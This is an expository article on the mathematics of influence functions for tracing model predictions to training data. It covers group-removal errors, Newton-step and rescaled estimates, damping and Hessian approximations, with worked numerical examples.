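# Limits of influence functions: groups of training examples, the missing cutoff, and approximate Hessians

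## What an influence function estimates

An influence function is a formula for estimating how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. The method comes from 1970s statistics. Machine-learning researchers use it to trace a model's output back to the training data, so they can find the examples behind a wrong prediction, catch mislabelled data, or study how large language models generalise. It gives each training example a number, which researchers can use to rank the examples.

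A machine-learning model's parameters are numbers that training adjusts to minimize the model's average error on the training data. Retraining without one example changes the parameters slightly, which changes the predictions too. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how large that change would be for a particular prediction. The query is the test example or output under study. The leave-one-out effect is the actual change in a chosen quantity, such as the model's error on the query, after retraining without one example.

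Retraining a model without a training example would show that example's effect, but doing this for every example is usually impractical. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* considers a model that takes one day to train on a dataset of 1,000 examples. Retraining it once for each example, one run after another, would take almost three years. An influence function avoids retraining by using only the existing model.

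### From a small change of weight to a removal

Write L(z, θ) for the loss, a measure of the model's error on example z when its parameters are θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Every example has weight 1/n in this average, and removing an example means setting its weight to zero. Unlike removal, a weight can change gradually. So give one example z some extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

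R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's own term in the average, which leaves training without z. (The other terms still carry the factor 1/n where a fresh average would have 1/(n−1), but rescaling a function does not move its minimum.)

The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so

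∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every ε, which means that the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] θ′(ε) + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The symbol ∇² stands for a matrix of second derivatives. Its entries give the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter moves, or more loosely, how sharply the function curves in different directions. The matrix for the training loss at the trained parameters is the Hessian, H. At ε = 0 the term with z's own curvature disappears, and solving for θ′ gives

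θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

This is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight. To get from the parameters to a query, take any quantity f(θ) that depends on them, such as the loss on a test example, and apply the chain rule:

df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Up to here nothing is approximate, but the result concerns an infinitely small change of weight. The last step extends the straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n:

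f(θ without z) − f(θ₀) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The right-hand side is the influence score of z for this query. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two linear approximations in this score, one of the curved path of the parameters and one of f.

An example scores high if the model fits it badly (a large gradient), if the parameter change it causes matters to the query, and if the other training examples do little to counteract that change. The inverse Hessian accounts for this last condition, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. They tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful, but under the full formula many of those images were harmful.

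Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to a training example, so a positive influence on the query's loss marks a harmful example. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect of removal, so a positive value marks a helpful one. Some papers also drop the factor 1/n. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) derives the score from the leave-one-out effect and then discards the constant. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that such conventions differ only by one overall sign or scale. They therefore preserve the ranking, but a reader who mistakes the sign will read it in reverse.

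### Convexity and damping

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that H has an inverse. Both hold if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. The standard example is logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that strong convexity makes the minimum unique at each weight and allows θ(ε) to have a derivative at zero.

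Neural networks violate this assumption because they can have many minima, training often stops before reaching any of them, and H may have directions with zero or negative curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of H before inverting it. In a direction with curvature c, the inverse then multiplies by 1/(c+λ) instead of 1/c. With λ = 0.01, which Koh and Liang used for a small convolutional network, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.99 in a direction of curvature 1 and from 10,000 to 99 in a direction of curvature 0.0001.

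Damping keeps the arithmetic stable, but it also changes the estimate, most strongly in the directions where the loss is flattest. Bae and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θ₀. A damped score therefore estimates how removing training examples would change a model that is kept close to its trained parameters.

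### The mean as a worked example

The average of n numbers is a one-parameter model simple enough to check by hand. If each number xᵢ has the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)², the θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, m. At θ = m, the slope of the loss on xᵢ is m − xᵢ. Every loss has second derivative 1, so H = 1. If the quantity of interest is the mean itself, the influence score for removing xᵢ is (m − xᵢ)/n, while the true change is (m − xᵢ)/(n − 1).

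Suppose nine people earn 30,000 a year and a tenth earns 130,000. Their mean income is 40,000. Without the tenth person it is 30,000, a drop of 10,000. The influence function estimates this change as (40,000 − 130,000)/10, a drop of 9,000.

Now remove a whole set S of k numbers. The actual change, or group effect, is

Σ (m − xᵢ) / (n − k), summed over the members of S.

The additive estimate is the sum of the group members' influence scores. It has the same numerator as the actual change but divides by n instead of n − k, so the actual change is n/(n − k) times the estimate. With n = 100, that factor is 1.01 for k = 1, 1.33 for k = 25 and 2 for k = 50.

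The shortfall comes from the term that vanished at ε = 0. H includes the removed points' curvature, but removing them lowers the total curvature, so the mean moves further than estimated. Summing exact leave-one-out effects would still fall short, because that sum divides by n − 1 when the right divisor is n − k. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* makes the general point that additivity is a property of the approximation, not of real retraining.

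For the mean, the correction factor depends only on how many points are removed, so the additive estimate ranks sets of equal size correctly. In a model with many parameters, the factor can also depend on which examples are removed, and the estimate can then rank sets of equal size incorrectly.

### Origins

The idea of shrinking a data point's weight instead of deleting the point goes back to a Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972). The jackknife estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn, which is the same as giving that observation weight zero. Jaeckel instead lowered the weight very slightly and took the limit. The memorandum already contains the formula −H⁻¹∇L for a single parameter, and it credits the name "influence curve" to Frank Hampel's 1968 work. Hampel (1974) developed that curve to study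 how robust an estimator is to small changes in the distribution of the data.

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) examines the effect of deleting an observation entirely. In linear regression, the exact change in the coefficients has a closed form, so computing it for every observation doesn't require n + 1 regressions. This change equals the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − v, where v is the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how unusual its input values are. For a mean, v is 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1) from above.

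Leverage can be much larger than that. One of Cook's examples relates employment to six economic variables over the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962. Removing 1951 moved the coefficients furthest, to the edge of their 35 per cent confidence region, although 1956 had the largest studentised residual (the gap between data and fit, divided by its standard error). Cook's figures imply that 1951 had a leverage of about 0.62, so removing it shifted the coefficients 2.6 times as far as the influence function estimates. The estimate treats removing a point as a small change, which is inaccurate when the fit depends heavily on that point.

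Early studies of influence functions used tiny datasets, such as one with 24 observations for a model with 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning with a logistic regression that had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images, and then applied it to neural networks.

### Step length, curvature and cutoff

The derivation leaves room for three kinds of trouble, which call for different evidence.

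One source of error is the length of the step. The formula uses only the slope at ε = 0, so it doesn't account for how the path bends further out. Removing one ordinary example among many thousands is a short step of −1/n. Removing a group takes many weights to zero together, which may move the model far from θ₀. Koh and Liang recognized this limit and left open the question of how all the patients from one hospital affect a model.

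The Hessian is a separate source of error. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, or a trillion entries for a million parameters. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, according to Koh and Liang. They avoided building the matrix by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors, which takes little more computation than computing gradients. This let them solve for H⁻¹∇f once per query and then combine the result with each training gradient. For the largest networks, researchers use simplified substitutes for the Hessian, such as K-FAC. A wrong Hessian gives a wrong slope at ε = 0, so the error remains however few examples one removes.

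The formula gives every training example a score but sets no cutoff for how far down the ranking to read. The top fifty examples can't be assigned a share of the total either, because the gradients cancel at the minimum, so the scores of all the training examples sum to zero. Most rankings also have no obvious gap at which to stop, though some do. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission on data that included only four children, three of whom were readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of those children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

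### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

A method can get the sizes of influences wrong but their order right, so much of the evidence is reported as rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values in two lists with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated orders. Swapping two neighbouring items in a list of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

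Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used it to define the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They argued that a method for tracing outputs to data should be able to predict what happens when the data change. To compute the LDS for one query:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
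3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, with signs set so that a positive score means that including the example raises the output.
4. Take the rank correlation between predictions and recorded outputs.

The method's score is the average over queries. Influence scores sum to zero, so ranking the subsets by the total score of their retained examples gives the same order as ranking them by the additive estimate for the removed examples.

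Two networks trained on identical data still differ, because they start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. This retraining noise makes step 2 less precise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the target as the expected output over the randomness of training, which is estimated by averaging several runs per subset. For one experimental setting in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 100 subsets, or 5,000 models in total, with a training set of only 1,617 small images of digits. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models were enough for a usable estimate. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) still describes such measures as requiring too much computation for routine tuning.

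An estimate can have a high LDS and still be far off on the size of the changes it predicts. For the mean, with half the data removed each time, the additive estimate has an LDS of 1 even though every predicted change is half the true one. The subsets are also random, so they mix examples that push the query up with examples that push it down. Koh and colleagues expected influence estimates to be accurate here, since the parameters should stay close to θ₀ when a random part of a large dataset is removed. The LDS does not test what happens when someone deletes the top of a ranking, where the examples all push the same way.

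## Mathematical analysis of removing many points at once

A group of training examples has its own derivative, which equals the sum of its members' derivatives and so contains no interaction between them. Introductions to influence functions usually discuss one example at a time. *Influential Instances*, for example, calls an instance influential if deleting it changes the model considerably. This wording can suggest that the derivative exists only for single examples and that adding up scores for a group is improvised.

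### The derivative for a group

Give every example in a group S the same extra weight ε and minimise

R(θ) + ε Σ L(z, θ), summed over the members of S.

The derivation for a single example carries over step by step and ends in

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ₀).

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the additivity to the fact that the same matrix, H⁻¹, multiplies every member's gradient. As with a single example, the term for the curvature of the group's own losses vanishes at ε = 0, and so does any term that depends on two members together.

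Suppose a dataset contains two near-duplicates. Removing one leaves the model roughly unchanged because the other remains, but removing both can change it more. Each example's influence score is the same in both cases. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* gives this as the reason the additive estimate is too small for groups of similar examples. The sum can also be ambiguous, as Choi and colleagues point out, because a total near zero can come from members that all have small effects or from members with large effects that cancel.

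Koh and colleagues note one exception to additivity, the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed examples. The quantity f changes with the group in this case, so each group needs its own calculation. Statisticians care about the self-loss because its average over all groups of size k shows how much extra loss leave-k-out cross-validation would measure.

### Nine identical rows

Suppose that only nine training rows use a certain feature of a linear model. The rows are identical, with x = 1 and y = 1, and each has the squared loss ½(θx − y)². Training adds a penalty of ½θ², which pulls the feature's weight θ towards zero. The part of the objective that involves θ is therefore

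(9/2)(θ − 1)² + ½θ².

Its slope is 9(θ − 1) + θ, which is zero at θ = 0.9. (Summing the losses instead of averaging them removes the factor 1/n from the formulas. From here on, H is the Hessian of this sum, including the penalty.)

Removing one row lowers the weight from 0.9 to 8/9, a change of −0.0111. The influence function divides the row's gradient, −0.1, by the total curvature, 10, which gives a good estimate of −0.01. Removing all nine rows leaves only the penalty, so the weight falls to 0, a change of −0.9. Adding the nine individual estimates gives −0.09, a tenth of the true change.

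| Rows removed | Actual change | Additive estimate | Sum of exact leave-one-out effects | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0111 | −0.0100 | −0.0111 | −0.0111 |
| 5 | −0.1000 | −0.0500 | −0.0556 | −0.1000 |
| 8 | −0.4000 | −0.0800 | −0.0889 | −0.4000 |
| 9 | −0.9000 | −0.0900 | −0.1000 | −0.9000 |

More accurate scores for the single rows would hardly improve the estimate of the group's effect. Even the nine exact leave-one-out effects, each measured by retraining, add up to only −0.1, because the other eight rows keep the weight high in each retraining. A single remaining row is enough to keep the weight at 0.5, so removing the last row causes more than half of the total drop.

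All the columns have the same numerator, the summed gradient of the k removed rows, which is −0.1k. They differ in the denominator, which is the curvature. Each row contributes 1 to the curvature, and so does the penalty. The denominator is 10 for the additive estimate, which includes every row, and 9 for the leave-one-out effects. For the actual change it is 10 − k, so when k = 9 only the penalty's curvature of 1 remains.

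### The Newton step

The Newton step in the last column uses the right divisor. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and jumping to the quadratic's minimum. Here the function is the loss on the remaining data and the starting point is θ₀. Write g_S for the summed gradients of the removed examples and H_S for their summed Hessians, both at θ₀. All the gradients cancel at θ₀, so the remaining data have the gradient −g_S, and their Hessian is H − H_S. The two estimates of the parameter change are then

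influence function: H⁻¹ g_S

Newton step: (H − H_S)⁻¹ g_S.

If the loss is quadratic, as in the nine-row example, the fitted quadratic is the loss itself and one Newton step reaches the minimum exactly. With other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses slightly. If the example uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) instead of the squared loss, the trained weight is 1.561, and removing eight of the nine rows changes it by −1.160. The Newton step gives −1.214, which is about 5 per cent too large, while the additive estimate gives −0.606, about half the true change.

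The Newton step takes more computation than an influence calculation because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, whereas an influence calculation can reuse one for every group. Its estimates are also not additive, so one cannot find the group with the largest estimated effect by sorting the scores of individual points.

### The error in two parts

Koh and colleagues used the Newton step as a halfway point and split the error of the influence estimate in two:

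actual effect − influence estimate = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − influence estimate).

For the nine rows with squared loss, the Newton part is 0 and the influence part is −0.81. In the logistic version with eight rows removed, the Newton part is +0.054 and the influence part is −0.608.

Their Proposition 1 bounds the Newton part. For a convex loss with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² and a group of k examples, its size is at most

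n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

C_f limits how fast the quantity of interest can change with the parameters, C_H limits how fast an example's Hessian can change, and C_ℓ is the length of the longest gradient in the training set. The smallest eigenvalue of the unpenalised Hessian, σ_min, is the curvature of the training loss in its flattest direction. (In this section λ is the strength of a penalty in the training objective itself, not damping that someone adds afterwards.)

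The curvature is cubed because the proof divides by it three times. The length of the Newton step is at most k C_ℓ divided by the curvature. Some gradient remains after the step because the Hessian changes along it, and this remainder grows with the square of the step's length, which accounts for two of the divisions. The third comes from converting the remaining gradient into a distance from the true minimum.

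A weakness of this argument is that it takes σ_min from the Hessian of the full dataset, although the bound depends on the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. In the nine-row example, the curvature is 10 before the removal and 1 after it. Only the penalty's contribution to the curvature is certain to remain after any removal, so a cautious bound would have λ³ in the denominator, which makes it very large for a weakly penalised model. However, the Newton part was small for most of the groups that Koh and colleagues tested by retraining, so they concentrated on the influence part.

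### When the estimate is too small

The influence part depends on the share of the total curvature that the removed group supplies. With one parameter, this share s is between 0 and 1, and the Newton estimate is 1/(1 − s) times the influence estimate. That factor is 1.11 for a share of 10 per cent and 2 for 50 per cent. The nine rows supply 90 per cent, which gives a factor of 10.

With many parameters the share differs from one direction to another. Koh and colleagues describe it with the matrix

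D = (I − H^(−1/2) H_S H^(−1/2))⁻¹ − I,

which is the many-parameter version of 1/(1 − s) − 1. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalised Hessian. None is negative, so the correction lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in none. It would be natural to conclude that the influence estimate is always too small. That follows only in special cases.

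Koh and colleagues looked for conditions under which the actual effect lies between the influence estimate and some constant multiple of it. They call this a cone constraint, because the points then fall within a wedge on a plot of estimated against actual effects. If it holds, the estimate has the right sign and never overstates the size of the effect. If the wedge is also narrow, the estimate ranks groups roughly correctly.

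They proved the constraint in two settings, up to error terms that shrink as 1/λ³. One is the self-loss, where the multiple is

1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²).

The other case is removing identical copies of a single point from a binary classifier whose loss depends on yθᵀx, with the prediction θᵀx_test as the quantity of interest. There the multiple is 1 + σ_max/λ. These multiples can't be lowered in general, because the nine rows reach them. If those rows are the whole dataset, σ_max = 9 and λ = 1, and the weight changes by exactly 10 times the estimate. The self-loss rises by 4.455, which is exactly 55 times the estimate of 0.081, as the formula gives.

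A wedge this wide gives little information about ranking. Koh and colleagues chose their penalties by cross-validation, and λ was small compared with σ_max, so the theory allowed very wide wedges. The points in their self-loss plots nevertheless followed a tight curve on real data, which the theory doesn't explain.

### Counterexamples

There is no cone constraint for an ordinary query and an arbitrary group. The constraint holds for self-loss because the gradient of the quantity of interest is the group's own gradient, and multiplying a vector by a matrix without negative eigenvalues can't produce a vector whose inner product with the original is negative. A query has a different gradient, so this argument doesn't apply. If D stretches the step mainly in directions that lower the query's prediction, the influence estimate can be zero while the Newton estimate is large, or the two can have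 opposite signs.

Adding a second feature to the nine-row example shows this. Suppose 1,000 other rows use only the second feature, again with x = 1, squared loss and the same penalty. One hundred of them have y = −2 and the rest have y = 2/9, so the second weight is 0. Removing the hundred rows raises this weight by 0.22, and the influence function estimate is 0.20. If the prediction is the sum of the two weights and we remove the hundred rows together with the nine, the additive estimate of the change in the prediction is −0.09 + 0.20 = +0.11, but the actual change is −0.90 + 0.22 = −0.68.

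The estimates also rank the two groups in the wrong order. Removing the hundred rows has about twice the estimated effect of removing the nine, but a quarter of the actual effect.

Koh and colleagues built synthetic datasets to show both effects. To reverse the sign, they drew 120 points in 60 dimensions from two overlapping classes and used a penalty of λ = 0.001. They computed both steps for every pair of points, kept the 120 pairs for which the steps differed most in direction, and then solved for a query on which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated. Removing only two points at a time was enough to produce opposite signs. Because they deliberately chose the pairs and the query, the example proves that such failures exist but doesn't show how common they are. To make the ranking fail, they put repeated points of opposite classes on two perpendicular axes. They could make the correction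 factor large on one axis and small on the other by moving the points nearer to or further from the origin.

The curvature of the quantity of interest causes further errors. A linear model's prediction has no curvature, but a test loss does, and this curvature always pushes the effect upwards. If all nine rows are removed again and the quantity of interest is the squared loss on a query with x = 1 and y = 1, the estimated rise is 0.009 and the actual rise is 0.495. If the query has y = 0.5 instead, the influence function predicts a fall of 0.036, but the loss rises by 0.045 because the weight drops from above 0.5 to further below it. This fits what Koh and colleagues observed on real data, where estimates of the change in test loss were reliably too small only for groups whose removal raised the loss.

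### Doing without global strong convexity

Proposition 1 and similar results by others require the loss on the remaining data to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount at every θ. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) argue in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that even convex models rarely meet this condition.

Logistic regression is the main example. A training example with predicted probability p contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only about 0.00005 once the model's score θᵀx reaches 10. As the parameters grow, predictions become more certain and the curvature decays exponentially, so it has no positive lower bound over all θ.

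A penalty does supply a minimum, namely λ, but the penalties that give good predictions are small. By a standard result in learning theory, the best λ for test loss is of order d, the number of parameters, when the losses are summed. Put λ = d into the bound of Proposition 1, with gradients of squared length about d and the other constants fixed, and it becomes

n k² d / d³ = k² n / d².

The bound grows with the number of training examples, n. Going from ten thousand examples to a million makes it a hundred times larger, even though each example then matters less and the true error shrinks. This matters for machine unlearning, where engineers delete someone's data from a trained model by approximating the model they would get by retraining without it. They add noise to mask the approximation error, and a looser bound forces them to add more.

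Some earlier analyses assumed strong convexity only near the retrained model or on the path leading to it. But checking this assumption requires already knowing roughly where the retrained model is, which is what the estimate is meant to approximate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins place their conditions around the Newton step, which anyone can compute without retraining. There are three:

1. Inside a ball of radius r around the end of the Newton step, the loss on the remaining data has a curvature of at least 1/C_op in every direction.
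2. Along the step, the Hessian changes little in its action on the step itself. The product of the change in the Hessian and the step has length at most C_h.
3. The product C_h C_op is smaller than r.

The remaining loss then has a local minimum within C_h C_op of the Newton step. For a convex loss, that minimum is the retrained model.

If the Hessian were constant, the gradient at the end of the step would be zero, so condition 2 limits the size of the gradient there to C_h. In any direction away from that point, the curvature makes the slope rise by at least 1/C_op per unit of distance, so the loss is increasing beyond a distance of C_h C_op. The lowest point in the ball must therefore lie within that distance, and condition 3 ensures that the ball is large enough to contain it.

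Condition 2 is also milder than the older requirement in Proposition 1 because it involves only one direction. Proposition 1 limits how the Hessian changes in every direction and between any two points, which is very restrictive when d is large.

### Error rates for logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins applied their theorem to a deliberately simple case, logistic regression without a penalty on n examples whose d features are independent Gaussian variables. They assumed that both k and d are much smaller than √n. The table gives the distances between the estimated and retrained parameters, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds hold from above and below, so they give the rate at which the errors grow, not only a limit on their size.

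| Set of k removed examples | Newton step to retrained model | Influence estimate to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | kd / n² | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5) / n² |
| Worst case | (k² + kd) / n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5) / n² |

For random sets, dividing the gap between the two estimates by the Newton error gives

(k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5) / (kd) = √(k/d) + √(d/k).

If d is much larger than k, the first term is negligible and the gap is about √(d/k) times the Newton error. With 400 parameters and 4 removed examples, this factor is about 10. The influence estimate's error differs from the gap by at most the Newton error, so it is also about 10 times the Newton error, still ignoring constants and logarithms.

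The Newton step is also more accurate for random sets when k is much larger than d, because √(k/d) is then the large term. For worst-case sets, it is more accurate only when k is much smaller than d. For larger k, k² dominates both columns and the rates no longer distinguish the methods.

The rates look different next to the size of the effect. Removing k random examples moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, according to the bounds in the proof. Dividing the gap by this movement gives a relative error of about

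(k + d) / n

for the influence function. Both terms are familiar from simpler models. The share k/n is the same shortfall as for the mean. The share d/n is the average leverage, because the leverages of all the examples in an unpenalised regression add up to d.

When k and d are both far below √n, this relative error is small. With a million examples it stays under about 0.2 per cent, again ignoring constants and logarithms. So the theorem proves that the Newton step is more accurate in a regime where the influence function is already good for random sets. The serious errors occur when k or d is a sizeable fraction of n. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random sets hold until k and d reach a constant fraction of n. For worst-case sets they expect an extra Newton error of k² d^1.5 / n³, because someone could choose the removed examples so that the step lines up with one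 unusual remaining example.

One experiment supports the conjecture for random sets. It used 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features, which is twice the square root of the number of examples and so outside the theorem's range. The Newton step was still much more accurate than the influence function, especially when many examples were removed. The result was similar for a logistic regression that classified film reviews from the fixed outputs of the language model BERT.

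### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, had earlier proposed a compromise between the two methods. They take a separate Newton step for each example, as if it were the only one to go, and add up the steps:

Σ (H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i, summed over the members of S.

Here g_i and H_i are the gradient and Hessian of example i. In linear and logistic regression, computing this needs no new matrix inversions, because each term equals the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the example's leverage. Cook's formula for deleting one observation uses the same correction. The estimate for a group is still the sum of its examples' individual scores, so we can still find the group with the largest estimated effect by sorting the scores.

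They tested it with logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. Two had roughly as many features as examples. The dataset of dogs and fish had 2,048 features and 1,800 images, and the email dataset had 3,294 features and 4,137 messages. The other three had between three and five times as many examples as features. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set, choosing random examples, clusters of similar examples, or examples with high influence scores, and retrained the model each time. In nearly every case the rescaled estimate was close to the actual effect and to the Newton estimate, while the ordinary one was too small. The exception was the sound recordings, where the rescaled estimates also had visible errors.

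Two further experiments compared the ordinary and rescaled estimates. On film reviews, the two agreed when examples far outnumbered features, but the ordinary estimate became less accurate as the training set shrank. On the dog and fish data, they agreed under a strong penalty and diverged under a weak one. This makes sense because more examples and a larger penalty each reduce the leverage of a single example.

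Rubinstein and Hopkins also use leverage to explain why ordinary influence functions often rank groups correctly. If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by nearly the same number and leaves their order unchanged. On images of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked groups incorrectly because the relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how the researchers chose the group. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

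The doubly rescaled influence function, from the 2026 paper, multiplies the rescaled sum by n/(n − k) to correct for the general loss of curvature when a fraction k/n of the data is removed. In the Gaussian model, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that the doubly rescaled estimate stays within about kd/n² of the Newton step for random sets, which is the size of the Newton step's own error. The singly rescaled estimate does as well only while k is no larger than about d. For worst-case sets, both stay within (kd + k²)/n² of the Newton step. In the two experiments with random removals, the doubly rescaled estimate was about as good as the Newton step, and the singly rescaled one was clearly worse for large removals. The second factor is the same for all groups of a given size, so it makes the magnitude of an estimate more accurate but can't change how those groups rank.

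### The rescaled estimates on nine identical rows

For the mean of 100 numbers with 50 removed, the doubly rescaled estimate is only 1 per cent too large, whereas the additive estimate was half the true change. The effect of removing nine identical rows is much harder to estimate. Each row has a leverage of 0.1, so the first rescaling divides by 0.9 and changes the estimate from −0.09 to −0.1. This equals the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects but is only a ninth of the true change.

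The second factor depends on the size of the whole dataset. Suppose there are nine features, each with its own nine identical rows, which makes 81 rows in all, and let the prediction be the sum of the nine weights. Compare two ways of removing nine rows:

| Nine rows removed | Actual change | Additive | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each feature | −0.1000 | −0.0900 | −0.1000 | −0.1125 | −0.1000 |
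| All from one feature | −0.9000 | −0.0900 | −0.1000 | −0.1125 | −0.9000 |

All 81 rows have the same gradient, leverage and score. Any method that adds up single scores, however it rescales them, therefore gives the two groups the same total, although one has nine times the effect of the other. Similar leverages don't guarantee a correct ranking of groups, because the groups' members must also overlap to a similar degree.

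This doesn't contradict the theorem about worst-case sets. That theorem considers the worst choice of examples to remove, but its data are Gaussian and contain no feature that depends on nine copies of one row. The 2025 paper's guarantee for the rescaled estimate explicitly assumes that the gradients and Hessians of different examples overlap little, and the more they overlap, the smaller the group it covers. For the nine rows, the formula allows a group of at most four.

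### Limits of the guarantees

All these guarantees are for convex models. They apply directly when someone trains only the last layer of a network by logistic regression, as in the experiments on images and text. They also apply indirectly to methods such as TRAK, which approximate a network by a related logistic regression, but they don't cover the error of that approximation.

For a non-convex loss, the theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins still shows that a local minimum lies near the Newton step if the local conditions hold, but it does not guarantee that retraining a neural network will reach that minimum. The rates also measure only the length of the error in parameter space. The error's effect on a particular query depends on both its length and its direction, so an error of modest length in an unfavorable direction can reverse the order of two groups.

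## Mathematical analysis of the Hessian approximations

The guarantees for groups in the previous section all use the exact Hessian. Nobody can compute its inverse for a large neural network, so researchers calculate influence scores with an approximation. H is again the Hessian of the average loss, and λ is the damping.

### Size, flat directions and negative curvature

The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters would take up about four million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Even a Hessian small enough to store may have no usable inverse.

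A network with two layers and one weight in each predicts w₂·ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1 and the loss is half the squared error, any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 2 and 0. The curvature is zero in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, because a small step that way barely changes the prediction. Inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives such zero and near-zero eigenvalues as its reason for using damping.

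Negative eigenvalues are harder to deal with. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, before the network fits the example, the Hessian is [[0.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.25]], with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. In the direction with eigenvalue −0.25, the inverse multiplies by −4, which reverses the estimated change in the parameters. A little damping makes this worse. With λ = 0.1 the multiplier is −6.7, with λ = 0.25 the damped Hessian has no inverse, and with λ = 0.26 the multiplier is 100. Damping has to be well above the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, point out that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not necessarily small.

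### How damping changes the scores

Damping multiplies the part of a gradient that lies along a direction of curvature σ by 1/(σ + λ). Klochkov and Liu multiply everything by λ, which leaves every ranking as it was, and obtain the factor

λ / (σ + λ).

The weight λ/(σ + λ) given to a direction of curvature σ is close to 0 when σ is much larger than λ and close to 1 when σ is much smaller. For Llama-1, a language model with seven billion parameters, the largest eigenvalue is estimated at about 1,600. With an illustrative λ of 5, the steepest direction keeps 0.3 per cent of its weight, while a direction of curvature 0.05 keeps 99 per cent. A direction of curvature 0.0005 keeps almost the same share, although the undamped inverse would give it a hundred times the weight of the direction with curvature 0.05. As λ grows, all the factors approach 1, and the ranking becomes that of the dot product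 between the query's gradient and each training gradient.

Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions of a language model correspond to general features such as sentence structure, and the flat ones to more specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared all twenty using the gradients of OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Paraphrases were easier to distinguish with damped influence scores than with plain dot products, because unrelated sentences generally looked more alike under dot products. This fits their suggestion, but twenty sentences are too few to establish what the directions represent.

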